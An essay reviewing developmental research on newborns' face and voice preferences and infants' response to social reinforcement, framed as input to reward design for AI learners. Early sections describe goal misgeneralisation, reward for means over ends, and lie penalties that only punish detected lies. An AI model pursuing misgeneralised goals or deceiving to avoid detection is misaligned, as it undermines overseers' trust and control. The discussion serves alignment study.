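# Infants' social reward as a model for designing reward in artificial learners

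## Reward, drives and the proposal to copy infant sociality

Human infants turn towards faces, listen to voices and repeat actions that make the people around them respond. Psychologists disagree about why. Infants may find people rewarding in themselves, or they may come to value people because people bring milk, warmth and relief from discomfort. The question also matters to some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), who propose to give learning machines something like the infant's social drives. They hope that such a machine would learn more easily from people and, more ambitiously, that it would come to care about them.

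Both hopes depend on *social reward*, meaning reward triggered by another person's presence, attention, feelings or response. "Reward" here is a technical term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a learner improves by trial and error and a single number measures its success.

### A learner in a maze

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) uses a simple setting. A neural network receives a picture of a maze, eight squares by eight, and moves up, down, left or right. Reaching an object in the maze, such as a red cross, gives a reward of +1 and ends the attempt. Every other move gives −0.1, and the attempt ends after 200 moves even if the network hasn't reached the object. A network that reaches the cross on its sixth move scores 0.5 in total, which is the reward of 1 minus five penalties of 0.1, while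 one that never reaches it scores −20.

At first the moves are close to random. Training then adjusts the network to make moves that led to better totals more likely. This cycle repeats with new mazes for three million moves.

The rule that assigns a number to each moment is the *reward function*. In the maze it would fit on one line of code, and it contains nothing about walls, corridors or routes, which the network has to learn. Stepping onto a square two moves from the cross gives a reward of −0.1, the same as any other square except the cross. But a competent learner standing there can expect −0.1 and then +1, so the position is worth 0.9. A square ten moves away is worth 0.1. This is *learned value*, the worth that something gains because it has predicted other rewards. Many reinforcement learners estimate value explicitly and use it to choose their actions, since the reward usually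 arrives too late to guide any single move.

In animals and people, the counterpart of the reward function is *innate drives*, sources of reward that don't have to be learned. Neuroscientists also call them primary rewards. Pain is bad from the start, and food is good to a hungry animal. Other things become rewarding through experience. A hungry baby may come to enjoy the sound of a parent's footsteps because milk tends to follow. Much of the argument about infant sociality is over whether a parent's smile is innately rewarding, like milk, or becomes rewarding through learning, like the footsteps.

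### Why the reward function does not settle the goal

A learner may not end up pursuing what its reward function rewards. As long as the only object in the maze is a red cross, a network that heads for red crosses, one that heads for any cross and one that heads for anything red all earn the same reward, so training does not favor any of them over the others.

Brown and Young tested which goal a network had learned by putting it in mazes with two objects and counting, over 100 attempts per pair, which one it reached first. A network trained on a red cross strongly favoured crosses over red things. Another, trained on a red diamond with the same reward rule, strongly favoured red things and only weakly favoured diamonds. Nothing in training required the preferences to be consistent, but scores that the researchers fitted to some of the pairs predicted the favourite in about 90% of the pairs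 they had held back. When they trained networks on a second object, a preference for the first object's features persisted. So what a learner pursues depends on its history and on which features stand out to it, as well as on its reward function.

The harmful version of this is called *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a learner stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) using CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the learner still ran to the end of the level and missed the coin. Shah and colleagues got the same result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), and also found that varying the coin's position during training helps. A learner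 trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to find them everywhere.

People show the same gap between reward and goal. Many avoid addictive drugs, even though taking them would feel good, because they do not want to become addicted. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, uses this example in *Reward Function Design* to show how learned value can outweigh innate reward. Some people with an addiction take naltrexone, which in effect edits their own reward function. Most of us would approve, but a programmer who had written that reward function and was relying on it might not.

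A designer can also make the opposite mistake and reward something as an end when it should have remained a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly this can go in a world of three states. The learner spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. An intermediate state gives a reward of −1 per step but leads to the goal, which gives a large reward and then returns the learner to the common state for a long wait. Suppose the goal's reward is 20 and the wait averages a hundred steps. The full circuit then earns 19 points in about 102 steps, a little under 0.2 per step. Now suppose the designer notices that the intermediate state is valuable as a route to the goal, and so assigns a reward of 1 for being there. A learner that stays in that state collects 1 point per step under the faulty reward, far more than the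 circuit offers. Under the true reward it loses 1 point per step forever, the worst possible result in that world.

The theorem covers only this toy world, and the damage depends on the prize being hard to revisit and the learner being able to linger in the intermediate state. A learner could plausibly linger on attention from people too, since it can go on collecting it all day. If infants value attention only because care follows from it, then a machine with a built-in reward for attention would treat as an end what is only a means for infants. Designers who copy the infant therefore need to know which of its likings are innate drives and which are learned values.

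### The missing reward function

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. For reinforcement learners, nobody knows which reward function would make a capable learner care about people. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes (2025) gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing them. It becomes superb at winning if it gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and superb at losing if the signs are swapped. If the reward is always 0, as Byrnes notes in announcing a revised *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, the learner acts at random indefinitely and develops no concern for anybody. Rules that sound sensible often reward or penalize something other than what was intended. A penalty for lying, for example, is in practice a penalty for getting caught, because the reward function can penalize only the lies that someone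 detects. Byrnes expects a powerful learner with the wrong reward function to be indifferent to whether people live or die.

His argument concerns systems that get most of their competence from reward. Today's large language models get much of theirs from imitating human text, though developers also train them with reinforcement learning. An *Asterisk* essay on Byrnes's ideas concedes that if such models are enough for general intelligence, his account of the brain has little to offer AI safety. Much of the case for copying human drives therefore depends on language models not being enough, though the simpler idea of using social cues as a teaching aid depends on this less.

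### From Turing's child machine to the present proposal

The idea of raising a machine through reward dates from the early years of artificial intelligence. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) suggested that engineers might program a child's mind and then educate it, instead of programming an adult's. He compared the design of the child program to heredity, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. The machine would learn from punishment signals, which would make the events shortly before them less likely to recur, and reward signals, which would make the events before them more likely to recur. Turing noted that these definitions do not assume that the machine has feelings. He had built one such machine and taught it a few things, but he thought his teaching methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

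Turing also saw that a teacher who can only reward and punish conveys little, because the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take many blows before learning it. He concluded that the machine needed other, "unemotional" channels, such as a language in which the teacher could give orders. The maze learner supports his conclusion, since it took three million moves to learn to fetch one object.

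In Turing's scheme the teacher gives the reward. Under the present proposal, the pupil would generate some of the reward itself, in response to a face, a voice or a reply. This requires more built-in mechanism than Turing hoped the child program would need. He compared the infant brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Nobody yet knows how much mechanism a drive that responds to people involves.

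The proposal has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, social cues help a machine learn. A newborn, or a newly switched-on robot, faces far more patterns than it can study, and *curiosity reward*, which is reward for novelty, surprise or progress in prediction, does not favour the patterns that matter. Byrnes's *Two subsystems*, revised in January 2026, describes a purely curious machine that spends forever finding deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds. Adding a drive to attend to faces and speech would direct it towards the things people want it to know about. Byrnes thinks this drive might be needed only early in training and easy to build, since a rough detector of human speech would be enough for the language part.

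The pull towards people need not be a reward. *Asterisk* describes a 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that starts with a detector for one object making another move. The model labels the likely mover as a hand. It then learns to read the direction of a person's gaze, using a built-in face detector and the assumption that eyes tend to look towards hands. A simple bias guides the learning of a harder skill, and nothing in the model amounts to a desire for company.

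The strong form of the proposal concerns motivation. Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), part of a research programme on how the brain computes social reward, is its clearest statement. People have innate drives that lead, at least some of the time, to compassion, helpfulness and respect for norms. So at least one reward function can produce these things, and engineers might learn from it. Byrnes does not want a faithful copy, because human social instincts also produce status-seeking and bloodlust, and because they operate in a human body, at human speed, within a human culture.

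Achieving the weak form would not by itself achieve the strong one. Byrnes's evidence is high-functioning sociopaths, who can correctly say what honour or justice requires but are not moved by it. He relies partly on knowing a couple of such people, which is little support for a claim about minds in general. But one case is enough to show that a learner can become expert about people without caring what happens to them.

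Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer, has made a better-known proposal of the strong kind. In August 2025, he told a conference in Las Vegas that developers should give AI something like a mother's instinct to protect her baby (Fortune, 2025). According to Entrepreneur, he did not know how to do this technically. A mother's drives are already directed at someone weaker who needs her. Anyone who starts from the infant instead has to explain how a drive to seek care from someone stronger turns into a drive to give care.

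### Three questions for the developmental evidence

Researchers need to establish what infants' social drives are before they can copy them. This requires answering three separate questions, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

To test whether an infant attends to a stimulus, an experimenter can show two pictures side by side, such as a face and the same features jumbled, and time how long the infant looks at each. With very young babies, experimenters commonly move one picture slowly across the field of view and measure how far the eyes and head follow. A reliable difference establishes an *orienting bias*, a tendency to turn towards something or look at it longer, but it does not establish reward. An adult will watch a wasp closely without finding it rewarding. Byrnes cites work by Morton and Johnson from 1991 for the view that a mechanism in the newborn's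 brainstem forces attention onto faces, and such a mechanism could operate without any reward.

To test whether an infant will work to obtain a stimulus, the experimenter makes the stimulus depend on something the infant does. For example, an adult smiles each time the baby babbles, and the experimenter counts whether babbling becomes more frequent than before and falls again when the smiles stop. If it does, the smile appears to be a *reinforcer*, an event that makes the behaviour it follows more frequent, which is equivalent to Turing's reward signal. The experiment needs a control because a smiling adult may simply excite a baby, and an excited baby makes more noise of every kind. A comparison group should therefore receive just as many smiles at moments unrelated to their babbling. The infants have worked for the smiles only if babbling rises more in the group whose smiles depend on it.

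The most direct test of whether the tendency is innate is to look for it in the first minutes or hours after birth, before the infant has had much chance to learn that faces go with food. This test isn't conclusive. A newborn's preference for its mother's voice may be learned, because a fetus hears that voice for weeks before birth. A drive can also be innate and still mature months later, or years later, as sexual interest does. Researchers who work with animals can control experience more tightly, for instance by hatching chicks in the dark. With older infants, an experimenter can test whether a smile remains rewarding when it no longer predicts anything else the infant wants. A learned value should fade under those conditions, unlike an innate drive, although a value learned over months may fade too slowly to detect in a short experiment.

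The hardest part is that the answers have to concern the same tendency. Suppose newborns have an innate bias to look at faces, and six-month-olds will work for smiles. Both findings could be true even if the reward value of smiles is entirely learned, over thousands of feeds during which the bias kept the infant looking at a face. Such a child might be indistinguishable from one with an innate liking for smiles, but copying each would require different code. For the first child, an engineer would write a mechanism that directs attention to faces and leave the liking for people to be learned from experience, which might not produce it in a machine that never needs feeding. For the second, the engineer would write the smile into the reward function. The weak form of the proposal needs only the attention mechanism, but the strong form requires knowing whether the infant's liking for smiles is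 innate or learned.

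## What newborns prefer to look at and listen to

Babies will follow a drawing of a face within minutes of birth. Goren, Sarty and Wu (1975), in *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants*, tested 40 newborns with a median age of nine minutes. They moved four drawings past each baby: a face, two versions with the features scrambled, and a blank outline. The babies turned their eyes and heads more to follow the face than any other drawing. The delivery staff and experimenters wore masks over part of their faces, so the babies had hardly seen a face before the test.

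Psychologists largely ignored this result for more than a decade, perhaps because it clashed with experiments in which one-month-olds showed no preference for faces. Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 24 newborns, averaging 37 minutes old, in *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline* (1991). *CONSPEC and CONLERN* (1991), by Morton and Johnson, two of the team, describes the procedure. Each baby lay on the experimenter's lap, inside a large protractor. The experimenter held a head-sized drawing above the baby's face, waited for the baby to look at it, and moved it sideways at about five degrees per second. She had shuffled the drawings and could see only their unmarked backs, so she did not know which one the baby was following.

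On average, the babies' eyes followed the face through 48 degrees, a scrambled face through 40 and a blank outline through 21. The replication succeeded, but the babies followed the face only 8 degrees further than the scrambled face, which they followed 19 degrees further than the blank outline. The presence of black marks on white held most of their attention, and arranging the marks as a face added a little more.

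A second experiment, with 41 newborns, tested which aspects of the face mattered. The babies followed a drawing with realistic features further than one with the features in the wrong places or one with three dark squares arranged like an upside-down face. When the three squares were in the positions of the eyes and mouth, the babies followed them an intermediate distance, but not reliably further than the upside-down squares. Newborns may therefore be responding to three blobs in a face-like arrangement or to something more detailed.

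### A crude detector and a learning system

The conflicting findings on one-month-olds turned out to depend on the task. Johnson, Morton and their colleagues showed babies one drawing at a time, straight ahead, and timed how long they looked. Five-week-olds looked about equally long at faces and scrambled faces. Ten-week-olds looked longest at the face, and 19-week-olds looked at it least. The researchers then sat babies of the same ages on an adult's lap in a motorised chair that slowly turned away from the screen, so the babies had to turn their eyes and heads to keep the drawing in view. This time the five-week-olds kept looking at the face longest, and the older babies had no preference. Within the youngest group, only babies aged 30 days or less preferred the face.

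Five-week-olds prefer faces in one task and ten-week-olds prefer them in the other, which a single mechanism can't easily explain. Morton and Johnson proposed two. *CONSPEC* is a rough specification of a face, present in the brain at birth, and perhaps no more than three dark blobs in the right places. The baby's eyes turn towards anything near the edge of vision that matches it. *CONLERN* is the system that learns what faces look like, and it need not be specialised for faces.

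On this account, CONSPEC keeps turning the baby's eyes towards faces in the first weeks. Morton and Johnson place it in evolutionarily old parts of the brain beneath the cortex. CONLERN, which depends on the cortex, learns from whatever the baby is looking at, which is often a face. During the second month the cortex begins to control where the baby looks and suppresses the older pathway, so the baby stops following drawings of faces. By ten weeks CONLERN has learned enough to make babies look longer at a face straight in front of them. By five months a motionless drawing no longer interests them much, but making the features move restored the preference.

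In the simplest version of the theory, the two systems have no direct connection. CONSPEC changes where the baby looks, and this changes the input CONLERN learns from. CONSPEC, the innate part, can be very crude, since it only has to pick out a parent's face from the other things a baby commonly sees.

Morton and Johnson warn that their technical use of "preference" does not imply "motivated interest". Even much older children may not choose what they look at longest. In *Quantifying preference for social stimuli in young children*, Dubey, Brett and colleagues (2022) showed pairs of videos to children aged three to nine, with people in one video and things such as spinning fans in the other. The children spent 64% of their looking time on the people. But when they could press one button to see people or another to see things, they chose people only 51% of the time, which is no better than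 chance. Among the 62 children who completed both tasks, the two measures were not significantly correlated.

Newborns could also have seen a face within thirty-seven minutes of birth. Morton and Johnson argue against rapid learning as the explanation, because the preference did not grow with age. In the sample of 41 newborns, the correlation between age and preference was slightly negative, and in a group of 20 on their second day of life it was −0.5. However, newborns do learn particular faces quickly. Morton and Johnson report an experiment in which babies less than two days old, on average, spent 60% of their looking time on their mother rather than another woman, with controls for smell. Dark-reared chicks provide a cleaner test. They prefer to approach a stuffed hen over less natural objects, but the head and neck of a similarly sized animal of another species attract them just as well.

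### Faces or top-heavy patterns

An upright face has more features in its upper half than in its lower half. Francesca Simion and colleagues proposed that newborns prefer any bounded shape with this property, and that their interest in faces is a side effect. In 2004, Viola Macchi Cassia, Chiara Turati and Simion tested this idea using photographs of faces with the eyes, nose and mouth moved into unnatural positions. Newborns still preferred arrangements with more features at the top, and showed no preference for a normal face over a scrambled one that was equally top-heavy. By three months, babies prefer faces but no longer prefer top-heavy geometric patterns, according to *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy*.

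Reversing light and dark can help separate the two accounts. If newborns favour any shape with more elements at the top, white squares on a black head should attract them as much as black squares on a white head. If they have a mechanism for finding real faces, they should prefer the dark squares, because light usually comes from above and leaves the eyes and mouth in shadow. Farroni, Johnson and colleagues tested this in *Newborns' preference for face-relevant stimuli* (2005) with 105 babies aged 13 hours to seven days.

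Babies looked longer at the upright arrangement than at the inverted one when the squares were black on white, but the preference disappeared when they were white on black. It returned when the researchers put a small black square inside each white one, like a pupil in an eye. Babies then looked at the upright pattern about 17 times on average and at the inverted one about 12 times. Photographs gave similar results. Fifteen of 16 newborns looked longer at an upright face than at one whose features were upside down, but only nine of 15 did so when the photographs were negatives. Babies also preferred a face lit from above to the same face lit from below.

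These results rule out a bias that ignores whether the marks are light or dark. They could still reflect a simple bias towards light shapes with more *dark* marks at the top, without requiring anything as specific as two eyes and a mouth. Brain recordings suggest a more specific bias. *At First Sight* (Ronga, Poles and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 study by Buiatti and colleagues, which found that newborns' brain activity synchronised more strongly with face-like patterns, and that other top-heavy patterns did not have this effect.

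Some psychologists think newborns know much more than either account implies. Slater (2002), in *Visual perception in the newborn infant*, argues that newborns have an innate representation of faces much more detailed than three dots, based partly on evidence that they prefer attractive faces. But babies in such experiments have often had hours or days to see faces, so this evidence is weaker than the results from the first hour after birth.

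The dispute matters less for engineering than for psychology. Farroni and colleagues point out that a top-heavy bias and a three-blob template have the same function. Either one counts as a face detector if it finds faces in a newborn's normal surroundings without too many false alarms.

### Eyes and voices

Newborns are also sensitive to where a face is looking. Farroni, Csibra and colleagues found in *Eye contact detection in humans from birth* (2002) that babies two to five days old preferred faces with direct gaze to faces looking away. The babies could have been responding to the pattern that direct gaze makes, a dark iris with white on both sides, without understanding that someone was looking at them.

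Direct gaze seems to affect what newborns learn. Guellai and Streri (2011), in *Cues for Early Social Skills*, showed 24 newborns videos of a stranger talking, then photographs of that person and someone new. The babies looked longer at the person who had talked to them, but only if that person had looked straight at them. *Premises of social cognition* (2020) describes the same result with 32 newborns when the speaker looked either at the baby or slightly above the baby's eyes. These small experiments are more useful than a looking preference alone for designing machines whose learning is guided by social cues, because they connect the cue to what the baby remembers.

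Newborns' listening preferences are harder to interpret because hearing begins well before birth. Newborns prefer speech to many other sounds, but speech differs from a click or a hum in so many ways that it needs to be compared with something more similar. In 2007, Athena Vouloumanos and Janet Werker compared nonsense speech with artificial sounds that copied its timing and changes in pitch. Newborns controlled what they heard by sucking on a dummy, and they sucked more to hear the speech. Because the sound depended on what the baby did, this experiment comes closer to testing reward than those that measure whether babies follow a drawing.

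In 2010, Vouloumanos, Werker and colleagues tested newborns with speech, rhesus monkey calls and artificial sounds. The newborns preferred both speech and monkey calls to the artificial sounds. They did not prefer speech to monkey calls, but three-month-olds did. The bias at birth therefore seems to cover something broader than speech, perhaps the sounds that a throat and mouth make, and experience narrows it. Familiarity alone is a poor explanation for the newborns' behaviour, because they had heard human voices in the womb but had presumably never heard a monkey.

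Newborns discriminate even less when the measure is turning towards a sound. Morton and Johnson describe a 1979 study in which babies turned towards a voice or a rattle almost every time at birth. The response fell to about 40% at around three months and then recovered. This dip resembles the one in face-following and may have a similar cause.

### Monkeys that grew up without faces

A direct way to test whether an interest in faces needs experience is to keep newborns from seeing faces. Researchers can't do this to human babies, but two groups have done it to monkeys, with conflicting results.

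Yoichi Sugita (2008) had human caregivers wear masks while raising infant macaques, so that the monkeys saw no faces for six to 24 months. When the monkeys first saw photographs of faces, they preferred them to pictures of objects, whether the faces were human or monkey. *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection Is Embedded in the Monkey* treats this as evidence for an innate template. Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues (2017) also raised monkeys with masked caregivers, and scanned their brains as they grew. These monkeys did not develop the patches of cortex that normally respond to faces, though they did develop patches for other things, including hands. Normally raised monkeys looked mostly at faces in pictures, but the deprived monkeys did not, and looked more at hands.

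The missing face patches are consistent with Morton and Johnson's theory, since a learning system that never receives faces should not become specialised for them. The results conflict on where the monkeys looked. Age may explain part of this, because neither study relied on monkeys in their first hours. In the original two-process theory, the crude detector controls looking only early in life. After that, a monkey that had never seen a face would have neither the innate bias nor a learned preference, which fits Arcaro's result. In later versions of the theory, according to *Face perception and processing in early infancy* (2015), the detector stays active throughout life, which fits Sugita's result.

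The results may also differ because the monkeys saw different alternatives to faces. Sugita's monkeys chose between faces and objects, whereas Arcaro's pictures also included hands, and masked people had fed and held those monkeys since birth. A weak innate bias might lead a monkey to prefer faces to unfamiliar objects but not to the hands that feed it. If so, both groups could have had the same innate bias, and the learned value of hands would have overridden it in Arcaro's monkeys. But differences in rearing could also explain the results, and Arcaro's team had only three deprived monkeys for its main comparisons. A better test would compare faces with objects and faces with hands in deprived monkeys during their first days of life.

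### Before birth

In *The Human Fetus Preferentially Engages with Face-like Visual Stimuli*, Reid, Dunn and colleagues (2017) seemed to have found a way to test humans who had not yet seen any faces. They shone three dots of red light, arranged in a triangle, through the abdomens of 39 women in the last third of pregnancy. They moved the dots sideways, away from the centre of the fetus's view, and watched with ultrasound. Over five presentations, the fetuses turned their heads towards the upright, face-like triangle 1.14 times on average and towards the inverted one 0.52 times.

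Anne Scheel and colleagues published a critique of the study's methods and analysis in 2018. One difficulty is that a fetus may not be able to see three separate dots. Reid and colleagues' formula implies that each dot spreads to about 12 millimetres across after passing through 30 millimetres of tissue. Ronga and colleagues, who later copied the device, give the distance between the dots as 15 millimetres. At that spacing, the formula implies that the dots start to overlap once the tissue is about 37 millimetres thick, and in some of the women in the later study it was 68 millimetres thick. The real blur is probably worse, because the formula in effect assumes that light is deflected only once, whereas it scatters many times in several centimetres of tissue.

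The polarity is also puzzling, because the fetuses saw light dots on a dark background, and Farroni and colleagues found no preference in newborns with that arrangement. Reid and colleagues cite a computer model of the fetal visual system that responded most to light dots, but then the preference would have to reverse around birth.

Ronga and colleagues tried again, this time tracking movements of the eye's lens, and found more movements for the face-like triangle at 26, 31 and 37 weeks of pregnancy. If the dots had merged into one blob, the two triangles should have looked the same, so a second positive result is some evidence that the fetuses saw a difference. But the comparison across ages included 26 fetuses, with eight or nine at each age, and the researchers excluded more than half of the younger ones, mostly because they moved too much. The newborn and chick experiments are still much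 better evidence for an innate bias.

### What an engineer could copy

A detector like the newborn's would be easy to write. It would point the camera at any light, bounded shape of about the right size with dark patches inside it, more of them towards the top. Things that aren't faces would easily trigger it, as they do in newborns. Newborns follow squares on a card, and Morton and Johnson report that a checkerboard designed to suit newborn vision drew a far stronger response than their drawing of a face.

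Such a poor detector is good enough for babies because of the objects and people around them. Farroni and colleagues note that few natural objects have the shadows of a face lit from above. Caregivers also line up their heads with the baby's when they start to interact. The faces a baby turns to usually belong to people who will talk, smile and come back, so CONLERN receives thousands of good examples, and after a couple of months the crude detector hardly matters.

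A machine might spend its early life among photographs, cartoons, car fronts and electrical sockets, any of which could trigger its face detector. If the detector only directs attention, a false alarm wastes a little time, as long as real people appear often enough for the machine to learn about them. If the engineer writes the detector into the reward function instead, the machine gets as much reward for looking at a card with three black squares as for looking at a person. Even a detector that only directs attention won't help enough if the machine rarely sees people's faces. Arcaro's monkeys had attentive keepers, but the keepers wore masks, and the monkeys learned to look at hands.

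## Whether people's responses reinforce infants' behaviour

A mother's voice can reinforce her newborn's behaviour. In 1980, the psychologists Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer gave newborns a dummy connected to recording equipment. Babies suck in bursts, and the length of the pause between bursts determined whether the baby heard its own mother or another woman reading a story. The babies changed their pauses to hear their mother more often. They could learn to do this by pausing for more or less time, so the mother's voice was not simply speeding up or slowing down their sucking. The experiment had only ten babies, all less than three days old, according to Artful Parent's *Newborns who calm at their mother’s voice*. Moon, Zernzach and Kuhl (2015), in *Mothers say “baby” and their newborns do not choose to listen*, add that none of the babies had spent more than 12 hours with their mothers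 since birth.

*A Melodic Contour Repeatedly Experienced by Human Near-Term Fetuses* describes another version of the task, in which the baby hears two short sounds in random order. Sucking during one sound turns on the first recording, and sucking during the other turns on the second. In both versions the baby hears a recording whichever response it makes, so its choice shows which recording is the stronger reinforcer, but not whether the weaker one is a reinforcer at all. To test that, experimenters use a *yoked control*, a second baby who hears the sounds produced by the first baby's sucking, regardless of its own behaviour. Moon and colleagues cite an experiment of this kind by Floccia and colleagues, in which newborns' control over the sounds helped to increase their sucking.

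Not every human voice reinforces newborns' sucking. Newborns can tell their father's voice from another man's, but in a 1984 experiment they did not suck more to hear it. Spence and Freeman (1996) found that newborns could tell whispering voices apart, but that whispers did not reinforce their sucking. Moon and colleagues tested the single word "baby", which lasted about half a second. The voice that newborns could hear by sucking alternated each minute between their mother's and a stranger's. The 36 newborns sucked 28.7 times per minute for their mother's voice and 27.0 for the stranger's, which is not a reliable difference. Earlier brain recordings had shown that newborns recognise their mother from that one word, so they can apparently recognise her voice without sucking more to hear it.

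In one experiment, newborns sucked more to hear a rhyme their mother had read aloud during pregnancy than to hear a new one, even when a stranger was reading. The reinforcer at birth may therefore be a familiar pattern of sound rather than the person who makes it.

### Reinforcement or excitement

Harriet Rheingold, Jacob Gewirtz and Helen Ross (1959) found that 21 three-month-olds vocalised more when an adult responded to each vocalisation with smiles, sounds and touch than when the adult did not respond. Hafen (2011), in *An Evaluation of the Effects of Adult Social Interaction on Infant Vocalizations*, points out that when the adult stopped responding, the infants lost both the smiles and the link between the smiles and their own vocalising, so the smiles may simply have excited them rather than reinforced their vocalising.

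In Bloom and Esposito (1975) and Masataka (1993), an adult responded to some infants after each vocalisation and gave others the same amount of attention, including smiles, at times that did not depend on what they did. Both groups vocalised more than they had with an expressionless adult, and neither experiment found a significant difference between the groups. On this evidence, excitement at the attention could explain the whole increase.

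Weisberg (1963) got a different result with 33 infants in six groups. Infants vocalised most when an adult said "yeah", smiled and stroked their chin after each vocalisation, and less when the adult did the same things on a fixed schedule. With only five or six infants per group, this result alone would not outweigh the other two experiments. But smiles unconnected to the infant's vocalising are a flawed control. A baby who vocalises often will sometimes do so just before a scheduled smile, and the coincidence may reinforce the behaviour. This would make the two groups look more alike than they should.

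Claire Poulson (1983) tested whether adults' attention reinforces infants' vocalising or merely excites them. In one condition, the adult responded after the infant made a sound. In the other, the adult responded only when the infant had *not* been vocalising. The infants received about as much attention in both. If attention merely excites infants, they should vocalise about equally in the two conditions. If it is a reinforcer, it should encourage vocalising in the first and silence in the second. Poulson's infants consistently vocalised more when attention followed their sounds, and in 1988 she got the same result with infants who had Down syndrome.

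Pelaez, Virues-Ortega and Gewirtz (2011) used this control with mothers who imitated their infants' sounds. According to the abstract on Behaviorist Book Club, the imitation had a reinforcement effect on 10 of the 11 infants, who were three to eight months old and at high risk of developmental delay. But each infant's test lasted only 11 minutes, with only two switches between conditions.

Hafen could not reproduce even the basic effect, as infants did not consistently vocalise more when attention followed their sounds than when they got no attention. One possible reason is that infants find hearing their own babbling rewarding, so an adult's attention may give them little reason to babble more. Poulson's experiments are still good evidence that attention can be a reinforcer, because we would not expect her results if attention merely excited infants. It is much less clear how strong a reinforcer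 attention is, and for how many infants.

### When the other person stops responding

Another approach is to withhold responses that an infant has come to expect. In the *still-face procedure*, which Edward Tronick and colleagues introduced in 1978, an adult plays normally with an infant, then looks at the infant with a blank, motionless face for a minute or two, and starts playing again. During the still face, infants typically smile less and look away more.

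If infants have learned that their sounds produce responses, they should try harder when the responses stop before they give up, much as people press a lift button several times when nothing happens. Psychologists call this temporary increase an *extinction burst*. Newswise's *Babies learn power of voice through experimentation* describes research in which five-month-olds babbled more when an adult's face went still, while two-month-olds' babbling did not change. The researchers also found that infants whose caregivers responded more to their sounds more strongly expected a stranger to respond. *An Association Between Phonetic Complexity of Infant Vocalizations and Parent Vowel Hyperarticulation* cites evidence that five-month-olds vocalise less when adults stop giving feedback. The increase and the decrease would both make sense if infants try harder for a short time and then give up.

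A still face is unresponsive, but it also does not move or smile, and infants may find that unpleasant whether or not they expected a reply. Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen used a *double-video procedure* to keep the face lively while removing its responsiveness. A mother and baby in separate places see each other live on screens, then the experimenter shows the baby a recording of the mother from earlier in the session. She smiles and talks exactly as she did before, but her behaviour no longer depends on the baby's. In the mid-1980s, Murray and Trevarthen reported that two-month-olds became distressed or looked away during the replay. Mothers' speech also changed when they unknowingly watched a recording of their baby, becoming less repetitive and less focused on the child, with fewer questions.

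The original sample was very small, and the babies saw the replay after the live interaction, when they may simply have been tired. In 1998, Philippe Rochat, Ulric Neisser and Viorica Marian tried the procedure with two-month-olds and found no reliable difference in how they responded to live and replayed mothers. Jacqueline Nadel and colleagues (1999) then put the replay between two live periods. Their two-month-olds became less engaged during the replay and recovered when the mother was live again, which tiredness can't explain. The evidence for sensitivity to social contingency is therefore mixed at two months and stronger by five months, at least for babbling.

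These procedures give better evidence that infants expect a response than that they find it rewarding. People can be annoyed when something they expect doesn't happen, even if they take no pleasure in it, as when a light switch fails.

### Responses that change how infants babble

The timing of a mother's responses can affect which sounds her baby makes, as well as how many. Michael Goldstein, Andrew King and Meredith West (2003) studied 30 infants who were eight months old on average. Science News' *Babble Rousers* describes the procedure. Each mother and infant first played together for ten minutes. For the next ten minutes, half of the mothers smiled at the infant, moved closer and touched the infant immediately after each vocalisation, without speaking. The other mothers did the same things when instructed through headphones, which was usually not just after the infant had made a sound.

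The infants whose mothers responded promptly began to make more speech-like sounds almost at once. They produced more syllables such as "da" and "gu", breathed more deeply and sounded less nasal. In the final ten minutes, when the mothers could play as they liked, these infants still produced more mature sounds than the others, although both groups vocalised less than before.

The infants can't have been imitating their mothers, who had not spoken. Excitement is an unlikely explanation, because the comparison group received similar smiles and touches. Sturdy and Nicoladis (2017), in *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?*, argue that the infants learned through ordinary operant conditioning, the process by which an animal repeats whatever was followed by something good. They describe the final ten minutes as an extinction phase, a period without the reinforcer.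 But the mothers were free to respond then, so the experiment did not test whether the mature sounds would disappear without responses.

It is also unclear why the sounds became more mature. The mothers responded to immature sounds as well as mature ones, so simple reinforcement should have made both more frequent. Perhaps the infants had already learned at home that some sounds get more responses than others. Hafen describes a 2006 study by Gros-Louis and colleagues in which mothers were more likely to respond to a consonant-vowel combination than to a vowel alone. An infant who discovers that its mother is unusually responsive might then try the sounds that got the most responses before.

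In a later experiment, *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning* (Goldstein and Schwade, 2008), mothers replied with speech to infants aged nine and a half months. According to *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words*, some mothers replied with a clear vowel and others with a word that alternated consonants and vowels. The infants who heard vowels produced more clear vowels, and those who heard words produced more syllables with a consonant and a vowel. They picked up the general pattern without copying the particular sounds. Infants who heard the same kinds of speech at times unrelated to their babbling did not change their babbling in this way.

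Reinforcement alone does not explain this result, because infants who received equally prompt replies learned different things from them. The replies also gave the infants examples of how speech sounds. Turing thought that a child machine would need some channel besides reward and punishment, and a talking parent provides such a channel and reward at the same time. For an engineer who wants social cues only as a teaching aid, the important finding may be that infants learn more from speech when it responds to something they have just done, which could happen even if the response is not rewarding.

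### Learning which person to look at

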